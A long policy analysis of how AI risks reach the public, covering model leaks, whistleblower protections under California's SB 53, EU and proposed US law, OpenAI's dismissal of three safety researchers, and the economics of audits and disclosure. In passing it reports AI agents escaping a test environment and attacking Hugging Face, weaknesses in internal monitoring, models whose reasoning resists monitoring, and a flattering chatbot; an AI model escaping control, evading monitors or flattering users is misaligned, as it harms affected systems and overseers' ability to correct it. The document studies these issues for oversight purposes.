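The developer should stop the leak at its source and keep its access records so that it can work out who else obtained the material. It should then tell anyone whose personal information was exposed. If attackers have stolen weights, it should also warn the government and the organisations most at risk, because it can no longer limit how the attackers use the model.

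The company should then confirm what is true and correct what is wrong. "These are early drafts" is a fair warning, but it leaves readers unsure which parts the company still believes. On March 26 Anthropic could have said whether it stood by the claim about cyber skill, even if it was not ready to publish the evidence.

A leak is also a reason to bring forward a planned disclosure. After the leak, Anthropic took 12 more days to publish its full account of Mythos. It had good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but by April 7 many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. In March, it could have published a one-page statement explaining the danger, who had access and when the test results would be released.

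### Whether leaks are a good way to inform the public

The Mythos leak gave the public 12 days' warning of something Anthropic was preparing to announce anyway. Defenders outside the programme could do little with it because it identified no flaw to fix. The report of unauthorised use was more valuable. It showed that restricted access had failed on the first day, which people needed to know when deciding whether to trust it, and Anthropic appears not to have announced the failure itself.

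Leaks are a poor substitute for regular disclosure because what gets out depends on which file someone left exposed or chose to pass on. Leaks also make it hard to hold anyone responsible for errors. If Mythos had turned out to be an ordinary model, Anthropic could have said it never published the claim, and Fortune could have said it had accurately reported a draft. An employee who deliberately discloses a danger can at least choose the relevant evidence and explain it.

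Fear of leaks may also make companies share less internally. In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting", an OpenAI system that let only formally admitted staff see or discuss some projects. The system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. But the crackdown reportedly intensified after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, and OpenAI denied that any specific breach had caused it. The case is therefore better evidence of the effects of fearing competitors and spies than of the effects of leaks to the press.

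The restrictions also left a lot of information accessible to staff. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It has since further restricted access to sensitive work, but there is no public evidence that this has stopped staff from learning about safety problems.

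Anthropic already withholds its models' architecture from METR, an outside evaluator, because it fears a leak. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. So few organisations can do this work that such a rule could leave some developers with less scrutiny.

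Companies can protect model weights and designs without hiding safety results from their own staff. Most employees don't need a copy of a model to do their jobs, but an engineer who is never told that it failed a safety test can't object to its release on those grounds.

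## Disclosing as an employee: internal channels, regulators and the press

An engineer who learns that a model failed a safety test has to decide whom to tell. Inside the company, she can tell her manager, use an anonymous reporting channel or go to the board. Outside it, she can go to a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Her manager may be able to fix the problem that day, and a journalist can make the company answer for it publicly. The law generally protects her most when she tells a manager or a regulator, and least when she tells an evaluator or a journalist.

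### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. In the US, federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

Many AI dangers don't involve breaking the law. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an employee might have realised that the agents could escape from their test environment. She would have been predicting an accident rather than reporting an offence, and Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the law would have protected her if she had told a government body.

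US government employees have had a broader right for decades. They can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. New York gives private-sector workers similar protection.

Contracts can also keep people quiet. A confidentiality agreement stops an employee from sharing company secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement stops her from criticising the company at all, even using only public information. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and that those who signed could not tell anyone they had, according to the San Francisco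 Public Press. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking up, and that whistleblower laws were little help when the dangers were not illegal.

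AI companies need confidentiality agreements because their staff know designs that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. Lifelong non-disparagement agreements are much harder to justify, since they mainly protect the company's reputation.

### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53 addresses both problems, but only for some people. Its whistleblower rules, in California's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw), forbid frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain reports or to use a contract to prevent them.

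A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover most people who work on safety or information security, or only a small team. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

Covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. The harm has to reach the scale that SB 53 sets for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths. It must also come about in one of three ways, according to the definitions on FindLaw:

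- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore excludes an attack on hospitals that a criminal directs a model to carry out, regardless of how many people die. It also excludes help with a weapon if the information is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

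Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 created new legal duties for companies, so the general law now covers more kinds of misconduct. For example, any employee can now tell the authorities that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework.

| Recipient | A danger that breaks no law (covered employees only) | A suspected breach of the law (any employee) |
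|---|---|---|
| Manager | Protected | Protected |
| Anonymous internal channel | Protected with reasonable cause | Probably protected, but the company may limit who can use the channel |
| Board | Not named, though a director may count as someone with authority over the employee | The same |
| Regulator | Protected if it is the state attorney general or a federal authority | Protected for any government or law enforcement agency |
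| Legislator | Unclear, because "federal authority" may not include members of Congress | Protected if the legislature is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
| Outside evaluator | Not a listed recipient | Not a listed recipient |
| Press | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

Large developers must run the anonymous channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Anonymity may not last, because few people may know about a given problem and the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who reported it. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard.

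An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. Placing this burden on the company helps the employee because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

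A lawsuit is also a greater threat to a large company than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. Even a protected report may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, so the state may be least able to act on the warnings that SB 53 newly protects.

### Whether late amendments gutted the law

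Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in early September 2025 limited the new protection to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about insiders revealing trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he couldn't recall the details of the late changes.

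The newspaper is right that the amendments left out many people who could spot a danger. AI companies often use contractors to test their models, and contractors can outnumber employees. But a covered employee can report a risk before it causes any harm, and needs only reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. The newspaper therefore goes too far when it claims that employees usually have protection only after someone has died or been injured. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not when they can report.

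At least one change, however, broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly put the threshold at more than 100 deaths, and the final law put it at more than 50.

### Protection in the EU

The EU protects more kinds of people than California does, but mainly when they report breaches of the law. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, subcontractors' staff and shareholders, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of that Act since August 2, 2026. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so details vary.

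Someone with reasonable grounds can report inside the company or directly to an authority. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect a person who goes to the press, if she has already told an authority that failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports within the company or to the federal government, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. A person would have six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

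The bill has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to introduce the protections again.

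### A contractor who sees a danger but no breach

Suppose a contractor in San Francisco tests a new model for a large developer and concludes that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer has followed its own framework and described her results accurately, but it considers the risk acceptable and plans to release the model. She thinks this is a terrible mistake, but she can't point to a law the developer has broken.

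| Law | Does it cover contractors? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not explicitly | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Probably not |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Not by itself | Only if she worked under an EU country's law and could reasonably allege a breach |
| Federal bill | Yes, according to Legal 500 | Yes | Probably, if Congress passes it |

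A contractor in California could argue that she is really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this might work for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could make the case for some contractors. She would be taking a large risk, because she would find out whether the argument works only after losing the contract.

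In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If she did the same work there and had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer was releasing the model without adequate safeguards, she might have a breach to report.

The federal bill fits her case best, though its scope is somewhat uncertain. Sayidali and colleagues say the defence amendment adds protection for contractors, whereas Legal 500 says the original bill already includes it. Neither version protects her today. If New York law governed her work, she might already be protected, because it covers contractors and reports of dangers that break no law.

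In California, the safest course for a worker who isn't a covered employee is to put the concern in writing to the developer and see a lawyer before telling anyone else. She could also raise it with a member of the developer's safety staff. If that person shares her concern and is a covered employee, he can take it to the attorney general with protection she lacks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been urging developers to avoid designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning, and Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

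OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its Astra model. In September, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside OpenAI, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. The fullest account of the investigation is a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished.

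Korbak and Balesni had legitimate reasons to talk to Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak's job involved dealing with him. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own version of it.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
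|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests; Korbak believes it was for raising concerns about monitoring | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; their safety concerns had nothing to do with it |
| Sharing secrets | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | There was a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers have described |
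| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| Explanation | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled | It generally keeps individual employment matters private |

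OpenAI also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not publicly described it. The public does not know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether it was connected to the Astra story.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not dismiss them for speaking out. While working there, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Zvi, who quotes both posts, also accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal.

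Outsiders have other reasons to doubt the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, something his job required, but gave no details. OpenAI has also had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. That history may explain why, by Zvi's account, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but it isn't evidence of what happened in 2026.

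A court could examine evidence that the public cannot see. SB 53 does not protect conversations with METR, but it might protect the concerns Balesni says he raised with a board member and a senior executive. He would first have to show that he was a covered employee, that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk, and that raising it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. It could argue that he had raised an ordinary disagreement about research, not a specific danger.

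On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. In its reply, which The Indian Express (2026) reprints, OpenAI said it was committed to outside evaluation and agreed that preserving that ability to monitor models required an industry-wide commitment.

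Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it has not done so entirely. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found several new weaknesses, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

The effect on staff is harder to measure. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Nobody has published a survey of its staff, but the dismissals have very likely made some of them more cautious. Three colleagues lost their jobs after a leak investigation, at least two of the three had been talking to an outside researcher, and OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what any of them did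 wrong.

### What written permission to speak to an evaluator should say

Companies have good reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. Spies target AI developers, and The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before its story on the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A leak can also make AI more dangerous. After the story about Astra appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried publicly about starting a race to build models that people cannot monitor. If a safety researcher's leak showed competitors how to build such a model, it could cause the outcome the researcher wanted to prevent.

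Disappearing messages protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. But once the messages are gone, a company can't rule out a leak, and an innocent employee can't prove that she shared nothing.

A company can reduce such disputes by telling staff in writing, in advance, what they may share. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to do this for work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic's staff can already talk to METR much as they would to colleagues. OpenAI's rule that evaluators must involve management before speaking to unlisted employees could deter an employee whose concern is about her manager.

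Written permission would need to settle at least seven points. The wording here is only a suggestion.

| Point | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| People | "You may speak to the evaluators on the attached list until March 31." |
| Subjects | "You may discuss test results, incidents, monitoring and your own view of the risks. You may not describe model architecture or customer data." |
| Channels | "Use the shared workspace or Signal. Keep all messages for 90 days." |
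| Privacy | "You do not need to tell your manager, and nobody else has to be present." |
| Doubtful cases | "Ask the named contact, who will reply within two working days." |
| Mistakes | "If you share too much in good faith and report it promptly, we will not discipline you." |
| Legal rights | "Nothing here limits your right to report a concern to a public authority." |

The list of people needs regular updates. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, then worked on the investigation as a contractor for METR, and has since joined METR's staff. An employee with permission to speak to "METR" might not have known whether that permission covered him.

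The rule on which subjects staff may discuss needs examples of what they may say about a secret design, such as whether it makes a model's reasoning harder to read. If an employee thinks an evaluator cannot judge the danger without seeing the design itself, she should be able to ask the named contact for an exception and tell the evaluator if the company refuses.

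## Judging how far to believe a disclosure

Most readers will never speak to a developer's staff or see its test records, so they have to judge the developer by what someone chose to publish and decide what to infer from anything missing. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modeling a seller who knows more about a product than the buyers do.

### When silence gives a company away

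Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

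The same reasoning could apply to AI safety tests. Suppose ten developers take the same test, everyone knows they took it, and their scores run from 1 to 10. If nobody publishes, readers assume each developer has the average score of 5.5. Those with 6 or more gain by publishing. The average of the rest is then 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with a score of 1 is silent, and readers can infer that it scored lowest. Economists call this unravelling.

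Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

If AI developers worked like this, a law against lying would be enough, and states would not need to require safety reports. But the argument depends on readers knowing that the company has something to reveal. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect let the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and called this an extreme assumption.

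Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that when investors cannot tell whether a manager has information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Silence still lowers investors' opinion of the company, but by less than the bad news would. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, adds that the tactic's success depends on how likely people think it is that there was news to disclose.

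### Which conditions AI developers meet

AI developers meet this condition only in part. Readers can reasonably assume that a large developer has tested a model it sells, especially now that California requires a report when a model is released. They usually cannot tell what tests it has run on models that only its staff use, or whether it has hired an auditor.

AI risk disclosures mostly fail the condition that readers can verify their claims. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with scales can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. "Our safeguards are robust" is as vague as the doctor's claim. "Testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded" is closer to the diamond's weight, but only someone with access to the logs can check it.

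Readers also can't simply assume the worst when an AI developer stays silent, because developers often have innocent reasons not to disclose, such as protecting trade secrets or preventing misuse.

Readers may not be suspicious enough when a disclosure leaves something out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some participants could choose whether to reveal private information to others. These participants revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports rarely get such feedback, because they may never learn what a company left out.

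Grossman also assumes that all buyers agree on what counts as good quality. But a security firm may pay more for a model that can break into computer systems, while a hospital would consider the same ability a threat. A developer can therefore profit from announcing a dangerous capability, so the announcement is weak evidence that the developer would also disclose a failed safeguard, which no customer wants.

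A long report can hide bad news too. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. It is sensible to read the summary of a 200-page system card the same way. If a company ran 50 tests and highlights five, readers should assume the other 45 went no better than the worst of the five until they have checked.

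Banning half-truths may not solve this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a model by the accounting researchers Beyer and Dye in which a manager has two pieces of relevant information. A manager who must disclose both or neither may disclose neither, even when they would otherwise have shared one. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could similarly lead companies to withhold information they don't have to publish. Together with the other failed conditions, this is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose specific facts as well as banning false statements.

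### What a missing audit report implies

How far readers should believe a disclosure can depend on whether they know about an audit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar models have a dangerous capability, and an audit detects it in 60% of those models but falsely reports it in 5% of the others.

| Result of auditing all 1,000 models | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
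|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse report | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Clean report | 80 | 760 | 840 |

A clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 9.5% (80 in 840), while an adverse report raises it to 75% (120 in 160).

Now suppose developers block half of the adverse reports, whether or not the alarm is real, and none of the clean ones. If readers know that an audit took place and no report appears, they can infer that the report was adverse. The chance of danger is then 75%, just as if they had read it. The chance would be the same if developers blocked a tenth or nine-tenths of adverse reports, since every missing report would still be adverse.

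Readers can infer less from a missing report when they don't know which models were audited. Suppose auditors examine only 500 of the 1,000 models and don't disclose which. The 500 unaudited models include 100 dangerous ones. Developers block 40 of the 80 adverse reports on the audited models, and 30 of the blocked reports concern dangerous models. Readers therefore hear nothing about 540 models, of which 130, or about 24%, are dangerous. Among the unaudited models alone the share is 20%, so a developer that blocks a bad report looks only slightly worse than one known to have had no audit.

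Secret audits also make clean reports less reliable. A developer could commission two audits and publish a clean report if it gets at least one. If the auditors' errors are independent, 128 of the 200 dangerous models would get at least one clean report, as would 798 of the 800 others. The chance that a model with a published clean report is dangerous would then be 13.8%, compared with 9.5% after a single audit.

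| What has happened | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nobody has audited the model | 20% |
| The only audit was clean, and the developer published it | 9.5% |
| The developer secretly commissioned two audits and published a clean one | 13.8% |
| Readers know of an audit, but no report has appeared | 75% |
| No report has appeared, and auditors secretly examined half of all models | 24% |

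Developers should therefore announce an audit before it begins, naming the auditor, the systems covered and the publication date. Announcing it afterwards is much less useful, because the developer could announce only the audits that went well. Announcing audits beforehand may also discourage developers from blocking reports. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models company disclosure and finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information.

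The publication date matters because reports can also go missing for innocent reasons, such as an auditor falling ill. If 10% of all reports disappeared for such reasons, and developers blocked half of the remaining adverse ones, 172 reports in the example would be missing, 74 of them on dangerous models. A model with a missing report would then have a 43% chance of being dangerous. If the auditor can explain publicly why a report is late, readers can tell whether the cause was illness or a developer's veto.

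OpenAI's November agreements partly meet this standard. OpenAI announced Transluce's work before it began, so readers will know to ask if no report appears. But Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, whether good or bad, so readers can infer nothing from its silence about those models.

Announcements could also discourage developers from agreeing to audits. A developer that expects a bad result would do better to refuse, because readers would still put its risk at 20% unless they took the refusal as a bad sign. A legal duty like the one in Illinois removes that choice. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how many audits take place and how good they are. A public register of audits, with their start dates, would make those assessments much easier.

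### Comparing the routes

An audit is only one way to learn about a danger, and it is often slow. The table compares how each route typically works, though a good contract or a careless publisher can change any entry.

| Route | Speed | Completeness | Independence | Control of misuse | Who answers for errors | What an injured person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured red-teaming | Days to weeks | Chosen threats on one version | Depends on who commissions it | Good if testers contain agents and withhold prompts | The testers | Use a finding to show what the developer knew |
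| Third-party audit | Weeks to months | Potentially the broadest | Good only if the auditor can publish bad news | Good | The auditor, mainly through its reputation | Use the report as evidence, though a clean one may help the developer |
| Developer's report | At release or periodically | Broad but selective | None | Good | The developer | Report a false statement to the state |
| Staged release | Early for partners, late for others | Partners learn a lot, the public little | Low | Good while access controls hold | The developer | Ask whether the developer warned those who could fix the flaw |
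| Flaw report | Often about 90 days | One flaw | High, unless a bounty restricts the finder | Good if the prompts stay private | The finder for the claim, the developer for the fix | Use the date to show when the developer knew |
| Incident notice | Hours to months | One event, often incomplete at first | Low without an outside investigation | Usually good | The organisation that ran the system | Protect accounts, keep evidence and seek legal advice |
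| Leak | Unpredictable | Arbitrary | Outside the company's control, but the source may have an agenda | Poor | Often nobody | Look for evidence that confirms it |
| Employee disclosure | Immediate if necessary | One person's knowledge, sometimes deep | Outside management's control | Better with a regulator than with the press | The employee, often at personal cost | Ask a regulator to investigate |

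Someone whose password may have been stolen needs an incident notice that day. A hospital choosing a model needs the developer's report and an audit that checks it. A software supplier benefits most from early access in a staged release. Red-teaming suits the narrow question of whether a safeguard holds, and a flaw report gets a weakness fixed after a model is on sale. If managers are hiding a problem, the public may depend on an employee or a leak to learn about it, because every other route needs either the company's cooperation or an outsider who happens to find the problem.

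Disclosure doesn't compensate anyone. To win compensation, a patient whose records were stolen in an AI-assisted attack might have to prove which model the attacker used and that the developer's carelessness contributed. Whether she could win depends on where she lives. Under California's and New York's disclosure laws, the state seeks the penalties, rather than the patient.

Grossman suggests that sellers can use warranties to back their claims when buyers cannot check quality. A car buyer cannot easily inspect how well a car was built but can tell when it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns. Refusing to offer a full warranty suggests that the seller expects to pay out often. An AI developer could promise to compensate people for specified harms, which would cost a safe developer less than a dangerous one.

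This would work less well for AI. In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas AI misuse also depends on attackers. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer owns. Insurance could cover part of the shortfall, and an insurer has its own money at stake when it checks a developer's claims. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should require leading developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. They also support legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as it doesn't create a gap in liability.

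### Using one route to check another

Readers can often compare a company's system card with the outside evaluator's own report. NPR reports that system cards can give few details of how outside evaluators reached their results, but that some evaluators publish full reports on their websites. If the evaluator's report lists a shortened test period and the system card doesn't, the reader learns that the testing was limited and that the company left this out.

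An incident can test a claim that no document could settle, as the Hugging Face attack tested OpenAI's claim to monitor almost all of its internal traffic. An employee can tell an auditor where to look, and the auditor can then check whether the employee was right.

A second document adds much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. In the invented example, two clean audits with independent errors would lower the chance of danger to 4.2%. If the second auditor only reread the first auditor's data, the chance would stay near 9.5%. For the same reason, ten news stories about one leaked draft count as one source.

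### Whether disclosure changes public trust

Large majorities of Americans want outsiders to check AI systems. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey in which 72% thought independent experts should run safety tests, while 48% chose the government and 37% chose each company. In Verasight's June survey of 1,690 US adults, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before release. The margin of error was 2.8 points.

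Those are policy preferences, and people who want audits may still not believe them. Surveys that ask directly about trust give mixed results. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. The survey took place six days after the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so respondents may have had that dispute in mind.

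When Fathom (2025) asked about governing AI, more people trusted technology companies (50%) than the federal government (35%). Independent experts ranked highest, at 56%. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that opinion reversed between them. Independent experts came first in both surveys that offered them as an option.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. One, with 3,002 participants, gave people information about AI audits and asked them to judge companies whose features varied. Participants favoured audited companies and valued external audits more than internal ones. This suggests that an audit helps a company's reputation, but people may favour an audited company even if the auditor had too little access to find anything.

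Self-reports may help too. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho used short descriptions of companies to test which characteristics affect trust, and their main result is the title of their paper, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. But studies of trust labels for AI systems have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one that found labels increased users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase.

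Disclosing a fault can lower trust without protecting anyone. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw no label, some saw one saying only that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning about the flattery, with or without an explanation of its effects.

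The basic label did not significantly change what people thought of the chatbot. The warning about flattery lowered their trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. The first effect means that about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot's morals more than the average person who saw the warning did. Yet the warnings did not reduce the chatbot's influence on people. The experiment concerned a chatbot's manner rather than a catastrophic risk, but it is a reason to doubt that a warning in a system card will change how customers use a model.

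None of these studies tested leaks. Cybersecurity shares fell after the Mythos draft leaked, which suggests investors believed its claims about the model, but we can't tell from share prices whether the public trusted Anthropic more or less afterwards.

### Being trusted and deserving it

A developer is trusted if people believe what it says. It deserves that trust on a particular point if what it says is accurate and it would also have disclosed a bad result. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes the aim as trust that matches a system's actual trustworthiness, so more trust is an improvement only when people trusted the system too little before.

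Suppose two developers each publish a clean audit. The first announced its only audit in advance. The second secretly hired two auditors and withheld an adverse report by one of them. On the earlier numbers, the first developer's model has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, while someone who had seen both of the second developer's reports would put its model's chance at about 56%. Readers would probably trust both developers equally, so a survey of public trust would not reveal the difference.

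The following questions are more useful than a publisher's reputation, and they apply to a leaked memo as well as to an audit:

1. What exactly does it claim, and what evidence would prove the claim wrong?
2. Which version of the system does it cover, with which safeguards, and on what date?
3. Who did the work, who paid for it, and who could remove or block any of it?
4. What did they ask to see and not get?
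5. Did anyone announce the work before it began, and have all the promised results appeared?
6. Would the public have heard if the result had been the opposite?
7. Does another source with different evidence agree?
8. If the claim is wrong, who gets hurt, and can they still do anything about it?

Few disclosures will contain answers to all eight questions. If the answer to the sixth is no, a reassuring result deserves much less weight, however careful the work behind it.
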